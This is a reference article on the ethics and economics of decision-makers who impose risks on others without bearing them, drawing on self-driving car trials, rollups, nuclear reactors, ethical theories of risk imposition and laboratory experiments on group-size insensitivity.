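# Decision-makers insulated from the risks they impose on others

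## Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

Companies, laboratories and public agencies often impose risks on people who have no part in the decision. The decision-makers may get most of the benefit, as profit, pay or a scientific result, while others would bear most of any harm. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have studied this arrangement in banking, chemicals, nuclear power and, more recently, AI development. They ask when insulated decision-makers, who would suffer little or none of the harm themselves, give it too little weight, and what rules would correct this.

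In December 2018, Google was testing self-driving taxis on the public streets of Chandler, Arizona. Some residents slashed the cars' tires and threw rocks at them. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose father told a reporter, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." His wife added that nobody had asked the family whether it wanted to take part. The boy was unharmed, as Maheshwari and Nyholm note in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), but in Tempe, also in Arizona, an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a woman, the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Ethical theories disagree about whether the trial wronged the boy even though he was unharmed. They disagree partly about whether to judge the trial ex ante, by his chances of being harmed before anyone knew the outcome, or ex post, by what actually happened to him.

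### The three-party model

In 2007 the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed analyzing such cases by starting from three roles: the decision-maker, who decides whether to take the risk; the beneficiary, who gains from it; and the risk-exposed, who would suffer the harm. One person can hold several of these roles at once. In an example from Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), a passenger in a self-driving car runs some risk of a crash and also gets the ride.

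Hermansson and Hansson attached seven questions to the roles. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, explain each of them. In slightly simplified wording they are:

1. How far do the risk-exposed themselves benefit? Some gains and losses have no price, so an economic study can answer only part of this.
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? The answer depends on one's account of fairness, which Hermansson and Hansson left open.
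3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? Cash can look like a bribe, and a benefit in kind may be a better offer.
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide on it? A town that votes for a power station has chosen part of its own exposure.
5. Can the risk-exposed get all the relevant information? Information is relevant if it would change what they do.
6. Are there risk-exposed people whom nobody can inform or include? Future generations are the obvious case.
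7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? If so, the public has less reason to trust the decision.

Questions 4 and 7 are easy to answer for Chandler. By the family's account, the residents had no say, and Google stood to gain. Question 1 is harder because residents may well benefit one day if the trials lead to safer cars, but so would people in cities that had no trials.

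An insider is someone in the organization who shares in the decision and its benefits, while an outsider is exposed to the risk but has no part in the decision. People who work in the organization's offices every shift can still be outsiders, as the janitors at Amazon's San Francisco offices were. In March 2020 they complained that their contractors had sent them, without warning, to clean rooms where people infected with the coronavirus had worked. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, Amazon had meanwhile taken great care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. A cleaner at Citigroup in a similar position said she would have stayed away had she known, so the missing warning was relevant information in the sense of question 5.

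Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turned the model into a procedure. The analyst sorts everyone concerned into the three roles, looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles, and deliberates about them. The deliberation covers whether each person's benefits outweigh that person's risks, how risks and benefits are distributed among people, whose rights are at stake and who holds power over whom. Hansson meant the procedure to supplement an ordinary analysis of probabilities and severities.

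*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to rollups, services that bundle transactions on the Ethereum blockchain to make them cheaper. According to the paper, the procedure marks two combinations as problematic and two more as needing scrutiny.

| Combination of roles | Status in the method | Example from rollups |
|---|---|---|
| Decides and benefits, without matching exposure | Problematic | A company that runs the rollup and collects the fees |
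| Exposed only | Problematic | A user who cannot withdraw money when the operator's system fails |
| Exposed and benefits, but has no say | Needs scrutiny | A user who pays lower fees and has no influence on changes to the code |
| Benefits only | Needs scrutiny | An independent supplier paid for each proof that the records are correct |

The same user appears twice in the table, and Ishmaev and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two roles is blurred. Someone who saves a little on one transaction while exposing a large sum to a small chance of loss is in nearly the same position as someone who only bears the risk.

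Their survey also suggests how common the first combination can be. Of 129 projects in a snapshot from July 2025, 86% let the operators change the governing code immediately, leaving users no time to withdraw their money. In about half, withdrawals would freeze if the few approved operators failed. These figures count hazards, and few of the 32 incidents in the survey involved the sudden code changes that users have most reason to fear. Most were outages or other service disruptions. Ishmaev and colleagues argue that the first combination encourages risk-taking, which is plausible, but their data do not test it.

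They describe the operators' exposure as "indirect". A company whose rollup fails loses fees and perhaps its reputation, while its users may lose their savings. So exposure comes in degrees, and the size of the decision-maker's share matters a good deal.

### How the cost ends up with someone else

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who were not party to the decision. Maheshwari and Nyholm list several such cases, including Groningen in the Netherlands, where gas companies profited from drilling while residents lived with the risk of earthquakes and damage. The residents had not agreed to the drilling, and the companies could ignore the damage in their calculations unless a court or government made them count it.

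Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a mortgage lender who earns a fee on every loan and soon sells the loan has little reason to check whether the borrower can repay, since the buyer of the loan will take the loss. Unlike a householder in Groningen, the buyer signed a contract, but cannot easily see how careful the lender was. Economists use the term without implying that anybody is dishonest.

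Limited liability is the rule in company law that shareholders can lose no more than they put into the company. Suppose a company with $500m in assets causes an accident that does $5bn of damage. Even if the victims receive everything the company owns, they or the taxpayer must bear the other $4.5bn. There is a good reason for the rule, since few people would buy shares if they could lose their homes over them. But it also means that once the damage exceeds the company's assets, any further damage costs the owners nothing.

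### A model of the insider's choice

Formal risk analysis measures a risk by its expected harm, which is the probability of the bad event multiplied by the harm it would cause. Goodall gives the example of a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, so the expected harm is one death.

The following model builds on that measure. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the works named above. An insider can go ahead with a project or refuse it, and goes ahead if

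**b > qH[s + (1 − s)w]**

where

- b is the insider's benefit;
- H is the harm to outsiders if things go wrong;
- q is the perceived probability, the chance of harm as the insider sees it;
- s is the return share, the fraction of the harm that comes back to the insider through liability, reputation or personal exposure;
- w is the concern weight, from 0 to 1, which is how much the insider counts each unit of harm that does not come back.

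On the right-hand side, qH is the expected harm as the insider perceives it. A fraction s of that harm falls on the insider, who counts it in full. The remaining fraction, 1 − s, falls on other people, and the insider multiplies it by w. Someone who counted everyone equally and knew the true probability p would go ahead only if b > pH.

Suppose a project brings the insider $10m and has a 1% chance of doing $5bn of harm. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4m, and at that rate $5bn corresponds to about 530 deaths. Suppose also that the insider estimates the probability correctly, so p = q = 1%. We set s to 0.1, the largest share of the harm that victims could recover from the $500m company described earlier, and w to 0.05.

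The expected harm is 1% of $5bn, or $50m. That is five times the $10m benefit, so an impartial decision-maker would refuse. The bracketed term for the insider is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the insider counts only $7.25m of the harm. That is less than the benefit, so the project goes ahead.

The missing $42.75m is the result of under-weighting, which means counting a harm to others for less than its full expected size. This differs from time discounting, which converts a future sum into its smaller value today. Even an impartial person might reasonably discount a harm that is twenty years away, so H here stands for the harm after any time discounting.

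The insider in the model may under-weight the risk for any of three reasons. Little of the harm may fall on the insider (low s), the insider may care little about the harm to others (low w), or the insider may think the accident less likely than it is (q below p). Laboratory experiments have studied whether real people have a low w. The value of 0.05 is only illustrative.

Small changes can reverse the decision:

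| Case | s | w | q | Expected harm the insider counts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1% | $7.25m | Goes ahead |
| More of the harm returns | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1% | $10.1m | Refuses |
| More concern for outsiders | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% | $10.4m | Refuses |
| Much more of the harm returns | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1% | $12m | Refuses |
| The same, but the insider underestimates the chance | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.5% | $6m | Goes ahead |

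With w unchanged, s has to reach about 0.16 before the insider refuses the project. If liability were the only way the harm came back to the insider, the company would need roughly $790m in assets instead of $500m. That change would stop this project, but the insider would still approve others whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. The insider initially approves any project whose expected harm is less than about seven times its benefit, and at s = 0.16 the limit is still about five times. The insider's test matches the impartial one only when s or w reaches 1 and q equals p.

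The last row of the table shows a limit of liability. The perceived probability of harm multiplies everything on the right-hand side, including the harm that would fall on the decision-maker, so no penalty will deter someone who is sure that nothing can go wrong.

A governance design is a rule or institution that changes who decides, what they know or what consequences they face. There are four remedies in the model. Liability, fines and requirements to hold more capital raise s. Professional norms, or choosing decision-makers who care about outsiders, may raise w, though it is hard to tell from outside whether they have. An independent risk estimate can correct q if the insider believes it. If these fail, a legislature can move the decision to someone else, such as a regulator or the people exposed to the risk.

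The model simplifies by treating the organization as one person. In a real company, a manager may collect this year's bonus and leave before the accident, which puts the manager's own s far below the company's. The impartial test also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Goodall discusses a patent in which a self-driving car, traveling between a large truck and a small car, shifts toward the small car, probably because hitting the truck would do more damage. This lowers the total expected harm, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody asked either group. The test cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

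### Two errors

The mistake discussed so far is going ahead while ignoring the harm to others. People who already have a benefit can also make the opposite mistake. Because their own supply is secure, they may ignore what others lose when the benefit is withheld.

Countries that develop small nuclear reactors can put people elsewhere at risk by exporting them or by withholding the knowledge to build them. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand find it ethically problematic to promote untested designs in countries with no experience of nuclear power. Indonesia, which has never run a commercial nuclear plant, is considering a type of molten-salt reactor that they say nobody has attempted before. If it fails, the people living nearby will suffer more than the company that sold it. But they also doubt that it is fair for the producing countries to keep the engineering knowledge to themselves. A country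 with plenty of electricity loses little by withholding it, while people elsewhere who lack reliable power could lose a great deal.

This second error can occur with the same values of s, w and q. Suppose the project would bring $60m to outsiders and nothing to the decision-maker, with the expected harm still at $50m. If everyone counts equally, the project should go ahead. But the decision-maker counts $7.25m of the harm, because some of it would return to them as blame or liability, and only $3m of the benefit, because they would receive none of it. They therefore reject the project, which leaves outsiders $10m worse off in expectation than if it had gone ahead.

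Raising s corrected the first error but makes this one worse. At s = 0.2, the decision-maker counts $12m of harm against the same $3m of benefit. More concern for outsiders does help, because w applies to their gains as well as their losses. But with s at 0.1, w would have to rise from 0.05 to more than a third before the decision-maker agreed to go ahead.

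## A risky project with separate winners and losers: what four ethical theories say

An impartial decision-maker in the model above compares a project's total benefit with its total expected harm. Many philosophers reject that comparison when one group gets the benefit and another bears the risk. A hypothetical project can illustrate their alternatives. It gives a thousand people $20,000 each and exposes each of a million other people, who gain nothing, to a one-in-a-million risk of death.

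The expected number of deaths is one. If the risks are independent, the chance that all million people survive is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one death is about 63%. The philosopher Johann Frick calls such cases "competitive at the ex ante stage", because the two groups' interests conflict before anyone knows who will die. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that many real risks have this structure.

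### Adding up costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis puts a price on the expected death. A value of $10m for a statistical life means that removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth about $10 to the person who bears it. A million such risks therefore cost $10m. The winners gain $20m, so the project passes, as it would with any number of expected deaths below two.

This is roughly how US regulators have worked for decades. President Reagan ordered federal agencies in 1981 to maximize net benefits to society, and Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the approach (Morgan-Knapp 2015, *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*).

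The usual argument for choosing the option with the best expected outcome is that doing so works out best in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of seat belts. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, making belts compulsory will save about a hundred lives a year, because chance variations even out over many accidents. A single rare decision offers no such averaging. A 0.1% chance of killing 50 people has a lower expected toll than a 10% chance of killing one person (0.05 deaths against 0.1), but nobody can know beforehand which will kill fewer. A regulator can reply that each decision belongs to a large set made by the same rule. Hansson accepts this reply for car safety but not for nuclear war, because no set of other decisions could balance it.

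Even a predictable total doesn't show who bears the harm. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. Sending in the only competent repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying. Venting the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying, for an expected ten deaths. Sending the repairman means fewer expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him out of fairness to him. The invented project spreads its risk much more thinly, but the million have a similar complaint because they get no part of the $20m that supposedly justifies their risk.

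### Comparing people one at a time

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million small objections do not add up to a large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Endörfer illustrates both rules with the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. The killing is wrong however many people it would help, because Bob would lose his life while each of the others would be spared only slight discomfort.

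When the harm is uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether to judge it ex ante or ex post. Ex ante contractualists, such as Frick, discount each person's burden by its probability. Each of the million then has an objection worth about $10. Each winner would lose far more, $20,000, if the project did not go ahead, so ex ante contractualism permits the project.

Cost-benefit analysis gave the same answer, but it would not if the gain were smaller. Suppose each winner gets only $100. The project now brings in $100,000 at an expected cost of one life, and any cost-benefit analyst would reject it. It still passes the pairwise comparison, because $100 is more than $10 and the number of people at risk does not affect the result. A defender of the ex ante view would need another principle to block the project. That is awkward for a theory whose appeal is that it protects individuals from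 being outweighed by aggregate benefits.

Morgan-Knapp also takes the ex ante standpoint but asks whether each person can expect to gain at least as much as they lose. If gas companies began fracking near his own home, for example, he would bear risks to his health, and his plot is too small for anyone to pay him for drilling rights. He could reasonably reject the drilling even if the region as a whole gained. The invented project fails this test because each of the million people expects to lose the equivalent of $10.

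Ex post contractualists assess burdens as they would be once the expected outcome has happened. Somebody will probably die, and it doesn't matter that nobody can yet say who. These contractualists therefore compare one person losing their life with another going without $20,000, and they reject the project.

The ex post verdict on the invented project depends on whether a 63% chance that somebody dies is high enough to make the death foreseeable. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of n people runs a risk of roughly 1/n, and treats this as equivalent to near certainty that somebody will suffer it. The project meets the 1/n condition exactly, yet there is a 37% chance that nobody dies. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death reaches 95% only when about three deaths are expected.

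The verdict also depends on how the risks are linked. Suppose the danger is a single explosion with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all one million people at once. The expected number of deaths is still one, but almost certainly nobody will die. Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists might discount a harm that is not foreseeable, and so could permit the explosion risk while forbidding independent risks to each person. It seems odd to be more lenient toward the project that could kill a million people.

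### Asking whether the whole system is fair

Hansson starts with a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others and looks for the conditions that override it. He tries five rules in turn.

1. A greater benefit to anyone overrides the right. This repeats the fault of cost-benefit analysis.
2. Only a greater benefit to the person at risk overrides it. This would stop all car traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for her.
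3. People may also exchange the same risk for their mutual benefit. She accepts the danger from other drivers and may drive herself.
4. They may exchange different risks. One person lives beside a factory whose product someone else uses, and benefits in turn from a factory far away.
5. The exchange must also be fair. Without this condition, a protected class could leave all the dangerous work to another class, provided the workers were slightly better off than they would be outside society.

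He settles on the last rule, which allows others to expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Taken alone, the invented project fails this test. But suppose the same 1,001,000 people live through 1,001 such projects, and each of them belongs to the winning thousand exactly once. Everyone gains $20,000 and runs the risk a thousand times. The combined risk of death is about 0.1%, which costs $10,000 at the rate used above, so everyone can expect to come out $10,000 ahead. The system passes the test even though about a thousand people will die. If the same thousand people won every time, each would collect about $20m while everyone else ran the 0.1% risk for nothing. To judge a real company or laboratory, we therefore need to know whether its insiders are ever exposed to risks from projects that benefit other people.

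Morgan-Knapp has two complaints about a later version of the criterion, published in 2013, which refers to a "justice-seeking" social practice. The criterion is meant to identify when imposing a risk is unjust, so requiring the practice to seek justice does little to help. The boundaries of the practice are also unclear. Judging each chemical separately would forbid too much, while no regulator could judge all of social life at once. The 2013 version uses sectors such as transportation or health care, and Morgan-Knapp expects readers to ask why the sector should be all of transportation instead of just roads. The choice can change the verdict, since the million might lose from this project and still gain from the sector it belongs to.

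The table shows how the results of the tests change when the case changes. A 63% chance of a death counts as foreseeable. In the fourth row, the winners pay $12 to each person at risk, which leaves every winner with $8,000.

| Version of the project | Cost-benefit | Ex ante, largest stake | Ex ante, no expected losers | Ex post | Equitable system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails if it stands alone |
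| Winners gain only $100 each | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| One explosion could kill all million | Passes | Passes | Fails | May pass | Fails if it stands alone |
| Each person at risk receives $12 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends on whether a net gain of $2 is a fair share |
| Everyone takes a turn at winning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

### The problem of paralysis

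An absolute right not to be put at risk would protect the million, but it would also forbid almost every other action, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Driving to get coffee might kill a pedestrian. In Morgan-Knapp's example, even going to sleep could contribute to a death if a telemarketer whose call goes unanswered leaves work early and is struck by lightning on the way home.

Robert Nozick, whom Hansson quotes, saw the difficulty with ignoring all risks below some probability. In traditional theories of rights, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Because these theories set no minimum size for harms, they have no principled way to set a minimum probability for risks.

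Cost-benefit analysis avoids paralysis because it grants no such right. Ex ante contractualists who compare the largest stakes avoid it by discounting, which shrinks most everyday risks to almost nothing. Morgan-Knapp's own test, however, leads back to paralysis. The Amish do not fly, but a falling plane could kill them, so they can expect to lose slightly from air travel. He proposes transferring some of the benefit to them. A tax on flights could pay for lower taxes, medical care or schools for the Amish, who could then expect to gain overall. He thinks Hansson's criterion has the same problem, because people who travel by horse and buggy probably lose from modern transportation as a whole. The same transfers would seem to solve the problem there too.

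Ex post contractualists have the most difficulty. Aircraft parts will eventually fall on somebody, and a serious injury is a greater burden than any one passenger's missed trip, so the theory seems to forbid all flights. Endörfer replies that full compensation can reduce the victim's burden until it no longer outweighs the passenger's. But full compensation, as Nozick defined it, leaves a person no worse off than before, and no payment can do that for someone who has died. Endörfer maintains that even where compensation is impossible, the theory forbids less than its critics assume. But the theory still forbids the invented project if we simply compare burdens.

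In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to keep the right against being put at risk by building limits into it. He gives everyone a right not to be put at risk without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. Someone with a bad cold might infect a colleague, but a general duty to isolate would restrict her far more than a cold would hurt him. Steigleder calls such risks F-risks, for freedom, and gives people a general permission to impose them. W-risks, for well-being, are those where a general permission would do too much damage to the people exposed, so imposing them needs a special justification.

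A risk can count as an F-risk if the harm normally does not happen and would be moderate and short-lived, or if the person who caused it could make it good almost completely. Property damage often qualifies, but death clearly does not, so the project would need some other justification. In doubtful cases, Steigleder would prohibit the action by default, because the agent can choose whether to act, while the people at risk can only wait to see what happens to them.

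### When the winners also make the decision

The calculations so far did not depend on who approves the project. Suppose the thousand winners, rather than an independent regulator, approve it. The stakes are the same, and it is not obvious that anything further has gone wrong.

**Conflict of interest.** The winners are likely to judge badly. If none of the harm returns to them and they count other people's harm at 5% of its size, as in the earlier model, they will approve the project with up to 40 expected deaths, when the cost-benefit limit is two. In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens discusses Johnson and Rehavi's 2016 finding that mothers who are doctors have fewer unplanned cesareans than other mothers. An obstetrician usually earns more from a cesarean, and most patients cannot tell whether they need one. Bovens also offers a kinder explanation. A cesarean is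 often safer when a birth runs into difficulty, and a good doctor may be more cautious with someone else's life than with her own. But he concedes that the gap disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that the cause is financial. This evidence also suggests that a conflict of interest pushes people toward whatever pays, which need not be the riskier option.

The best reply is that this explains only why people with a stake in the outcome make bad decisions. If the winners reach the same decision a fair regulator would have, nobody is worse off because the winners made it. That seems right, but the million could not verify that the decisions match without an independent estimate of the risk, and whoever produced that estimate would be doing much of the regulator's job.

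**Consent.** The million people never agreed to the risk. But if each of them must agree, any one of them can block the project or hold out for a large part of the $20m. Hansson points out that such vetoes would soon stop everything, since one neighbor could forbid the other's car and have his own coal stove forbidden in return. Asking what reasonable people would agree to removes the vetoes, but also most of what made consent attractive. Hansson also doubts that reasonable people would all use the same rule for decisions under risk.

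**Power over others.** In Maheshwari and Nyholm's view, the wrong is one party's power to endanger another at will and with impunity. They compare it to slavery under a kind master, who never interferes but could whenever he liked. In the Arizona case, they say, companies moved their tests of self-driving cars from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. Because this complaint does not depend on an injury, it would still hold in the invented case if the project went ahead and all million people lived.

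However, the objection may be to unchecked power rather than to winners making the decision. A regulator who answered to nobody would dominate the million just as much. Winners would dominate them much less if they had to justify themselves to a court and the people at risk could stop them. Maheshwari and Nyholm could probably accept this, because they treat domination as a matter of degree that depends on how reliable and accessible such safeguards are. The remedy would then be to hold whoever decides accountable.

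**Participation.** Jonker (2020) argues in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* that people can reasonably differ over how much a worst case matters. Suppose a rescuer can reach a choking man either by kicking down a neighbor's door or by blowing it open, with a small chance of burning down the neighbor's house. The expected loss may be the same either way, but the neighbor may care far more about losing the house than the expected loss suggests. A decision-maker also cannot simply ask people how they feel about risk. If a factory owner is choosing between one emergency exit and two, workers who need jobs may understate their worry about fire.

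Jonker therefore proposes a Participation Principle. People have a claim to take part in a decision to the extent that the decision puts them at risk, taking part is practicable, and their participation would make the decision reflect their own attitude to risk. The principle's drawback is the second of the two errors described earlier. If all 1,001,000 people voted on the invented project, the million would have no selfish reason to approve it, even if each winner stood to gain a thousand times as much. But people can participate without a referendum, for example through a small panel of residents that hears evidence and sets conditions, as one did in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976.

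Where participation is impossible or unreliable, Jonker proposes a Vulnerability Veto. Between otherwise equal options, the decision-maker must choose the one that puts less risk on vulnerable people, those whom a setback could push into poverty. If two options have the same expected effect on well-being, this means choosing the one with the better worst case. The veto is weak because options are seldom otherwise equal, and Jonker accepts that a larger expected benefit can outweigh it. But it does settle what form compensation should take.

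### Compensation that someone actually pays

The winners could pay $10 to each of the million people and still keep $10,000 apiece. Cost-benefit analysis requires only that they could do this. Economists call such a project a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, while a Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Morgan-Knapp requires a Pareto improvement in expectation, so the winners have to hand over the money or make the project safer. He considers this the main difference between his view and the official American one. Nearly everyone agrees that a benefit can make up for a risk to the same person, but he denies that a benefit to one person can make up for a risk to another.

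It is less clear that ex ante contractualists who compare the largest stakes can require the payment. Endörfer argues that they can, because the payment improves the prospects of everyone at risk. But he assumes that requiring compensation adds little to what the activity costs society. In the invented case, the payment costs each winner $10,000 and brings each person at risk $10, so a winner's objection to making the payment is far larger than an at-risk person's objection to going without it.

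The timing of the payment also matters. Endörfer imagines an Amish farmer named Jeb who has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane. The airlines could give everyone under the flight path $0.50 now, or give $500,000 to anyone who is hit. Both offers have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent between them, and would take the money now if it rose to $1. If the debris then tears off Jeb's arm, it would be callous to tell him that he has already been paid his fifty cents, but Endörfer thinks ex ante contractualists have nothing else to offer him.

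Ex ante contractualists could answer that everybody has a duty to help an injured man. If that duty amounts to a ride to the hospital, it leaves Jeb far worse off than $500,000 would. If it amounts to $500,000, ex post contractualists can also permit air travel, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. Ex ante contractualists could also say that most people are risk-averse and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer replies that a large enough payment in advance would still persuade people to forgo it.

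The Vulnerability Veto gives a better reason, at least where the people at risk are close to poverty. The two offers have the same expected value, but the worst case is much better with the later payment. For the invented project, the choice would be between paying everyone $10 now and paying $10m to the family of anyone who dies, at the same expected cost. The second offer protects a family that depends on one income. It does nothing for the person who dies, and Morgan-Knapp notes that when death is almost instant, a payment in advance may be the only kind that can benefit the victim.

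Morgan-Knapp thinks ordinary negligence law is not enough, because a careful company can still poison a well. Strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, covers that case but fails if the company goes bankrupt or has moved its dangerous business into a subsidiary with few assets. To ensure that the money is available, he suggests that companies pay into a fund in advance or buy bonds large enough to cover the worst case. When the bonds matured, the holder would get the money back with interest, minus any payments to victims.

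For the invented project, a $50m bond would cover five deaths at $10m each. If the risks are independent, the chance of more than five deaths is below 0.1%. The bond is two and a half times what the project earns, although the winners would expect to get most of it back. If the danger is instead a single explosion that could kill all one million people, compensation in the worst case would be $10 trillion, which no bond could cover.

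Compensation also tends to draw risks toward the poor. An extra dollar means more to someone with little money, so a company can satisfy a poor neighborhood more cheaply than a rich one. Morgan-Knapp replies that the people there must still expect to be no worse off. He agrees that past injustice may entitle them to more, but thinks the government as a whole should provide it, separately from any decision about a particular risk.

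## Laboratory experiments on shifting costs to other people

In the first section's model, the insider counted harm to outsiders at 5% of its size, a figure chosen for illustration. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure the real figure by offering volunteers money for choices that cost other people money or cause them pain. Some volunteers spared strangers more than they spared themselves, while others imposed losses many times larger than their own gain. The results depended heavily on how many people were harmed and on the kind of harm.

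### One decider and up to forty payers

Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014), in *Us and Them*, had 383 students at the University of Munich play a series of games over the internet. In each game, a decider chooses how many units of a good to provide, from 0 to 10. A receiver, who starts out poorer than everyone else, benefits from the good, and a number of payers bear the cost. If the decider provides x units, the payoffs in tokens are:

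- decider: 15 + ax
- receiver: 5 + bx
- each payer: 15 − cx

The numbers a, b and c varied between games, and each token was worth €0.50. Each student was randomly assigned to a version with 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers and made twelve choices as the decider. Afterwards, the researchers randomly drew one game and one decider from each group and paid everyone accordingly.

In the main games, each unit gave the decider one token and took one token from every payer, so the total cost grew with the number of payers. The receiver gained up to 0.8 tokens per unit in the smaller groups and one token in the group with forty payers.

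When the number of payers rose from one to three, average provision fell by about a quarter. It hardly changed as more payers were added, averaging 5.83 units with six payers and 5.68 with forty. With forty payers, the decider and the receiver each gained about 5.7 tokens on average, while the group as a whole lost 216 tokens, or €108.

In a second set of games, the decider gained nothing. Provision fell by a third as the number of payers rose from one to three and then leveled off again, so selfishness alone cannot explain the pattern.

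| Payers | Units provided when the decider gains | Effect of each unit on the group's total | Units provided when the decider gains nothing | Effect of each unit on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | +0.8 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.9 | −1.2 | 3.3 | −2 |
| 6 | 5.8 | −4.2 | 3.3 | −5 |
| 40 | 5.7 | −38 | 3.4 | −39 |

The students did respond to the size of each payer's loss. With forty payers, they provided 5.7 units when a unit cost each payer a full token and 8.1 when it cost each payer a fifth of a token. In another game, which Schumacher and colleagues left out of their main analysis, a unit always cost the payers 1.5 tokens in total, however many of them shared the cost. On average, students provided more units when more payers shared the cost, from 5.0 with one payer to 5.8 with three and 6.4 with six.

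The result probably isn't explained by differences in the odds that a student's choice would count, which were 1 in 504 in a group with forty payers and 1 in 36 in a group with one. Students expect to give up less by being generous when their choice is unlikely to count, which should have reduced provision in the largest group. The researchers also checked for such an effect in simpler games, where students could give some of their own tokens to the receiver at no cost to the payers, and found that the number of payers made no difference.

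### Selfishness, equality and insensitivity to numbers

An average that stays flat as the number of payers rises does not prove that anyone ignores that number. A purely selfish decider who earns a token per unit will provide all ten units whether there is one payer or forty. A decider who cares only about the worst-off person will also make the same choice regardless of the number of payers. If each unit moves one token from each payer to the receiver, five units leave the receiver and every payer with ten tokens, however many payers there are.

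Schumacher and colleagues used the simpler giving games to sort the students into types. They classed 60.6% as closest to selfish, 31.5% as closest to helping the worst-off and 7.9% as closest to maximizing the group's total. These labels are rough, because with forty payers the students classed as selfish provided 6.5 units on average when ten would have benefited them most, and 2.9 when they had nothing to gain. The students classed as maximizing the total behaved as expected, cutting provision from 9.6 units with one payer to 2.3 with three, but only five of them were in the forty-payer version.

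*One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the research, used new games to separate these motives. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), by the same four economists, describes the games. They had 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers, and in some only the decider or only the receiver gained. As the number of payers rose, provision again fell at first and then leveled off. In one game with 32 payers, the average choice brought benefits of 11.2 tokens and cost the payers a total of 179.2.

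About 40% of the participants cared somewhat about others but ignored the number of payers when only the decider gained. A similar share did so when only the receiver gained, and about 65% did so in at least one of the two situations. These figures imply that only about 15% did so in both. But Schumacher and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between the two kinds of insensitivity, which is hard to reconcile with such a small overlap, so the 65% is best treated as a rough upper figure.

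About a quarter of the participants who gave the most to the poor receiver in the simple games still took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and spread across many people.

### A concern weight that shrinks as the group grows

The earlier model gives the insider a single concern weight, w, for every unit of harm that falls on someone else. Applied to the Munich games, with the receiver's gain counted at w too, it implies that a decider who earns one token per unit should go ahead if

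**1 + wb > wn**

where n is the number of payers and each of them loses one token. This means going ahead if w is below 1/(n − b). The limit is about 0.45 with three payers, 0.19 with six and 0.026 with forty. Someone with w = 0.05, the value used in the first section, should provide all ten units with six payers and none with forty.

Average provision was no lower with forty payers than with six. Either very few students had a w between 0.026 and 0.19, or w falls as the number of people harmed rises. The individual results from the later games favor the second explanation for many participants.

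The 2014 paper expresses this with a utility function. In slightly rearranged form, the decider chooses x to maximize

**αD^ρ + ½(1 − α)R^ρ + g(n)P^ρ**

where

- D, R and P are the payoffs of the decider, the receiver and each payer;
- α is the weight the decider gives to her own payoff;
- ρ, between 0 and 1, makes an extra token count for more when a person has few;
- g(n) is the weight she gives to the payers as a group.

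With a single payer, g is the weight the receiver gives that payer. If she cared as much about each of forty payers, g would be forty times as large. The choices fit a g that rises between one payer and three and then stays almost level, so each person in a group of forty gets about 7.5% (3/40) of the weight given to each person in a group of three.

A given cost counts for even less when more people share it. Suppose a physician recommends an inessential $10,000 treatment and a million policyholders share the bill, paying one cent each. The physician's concern for the group stops growing as the group gets larger, but each member's loss keeps shrinking, so the physician gives the $10,000 hardly any weight. Schumacher and colleagues distinguish this effect from moral hazard that depends on hidden information, because it could happen even if the insurer knew everything the physician knew.

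They suggest that people judge a group by imagining a typical member. Losing one token is easy to imagine, and the picture is the same whether one person loses it or forty do. Better information may not be enough to correct this, since the students' screens already showed each party's payoff and the group's total.

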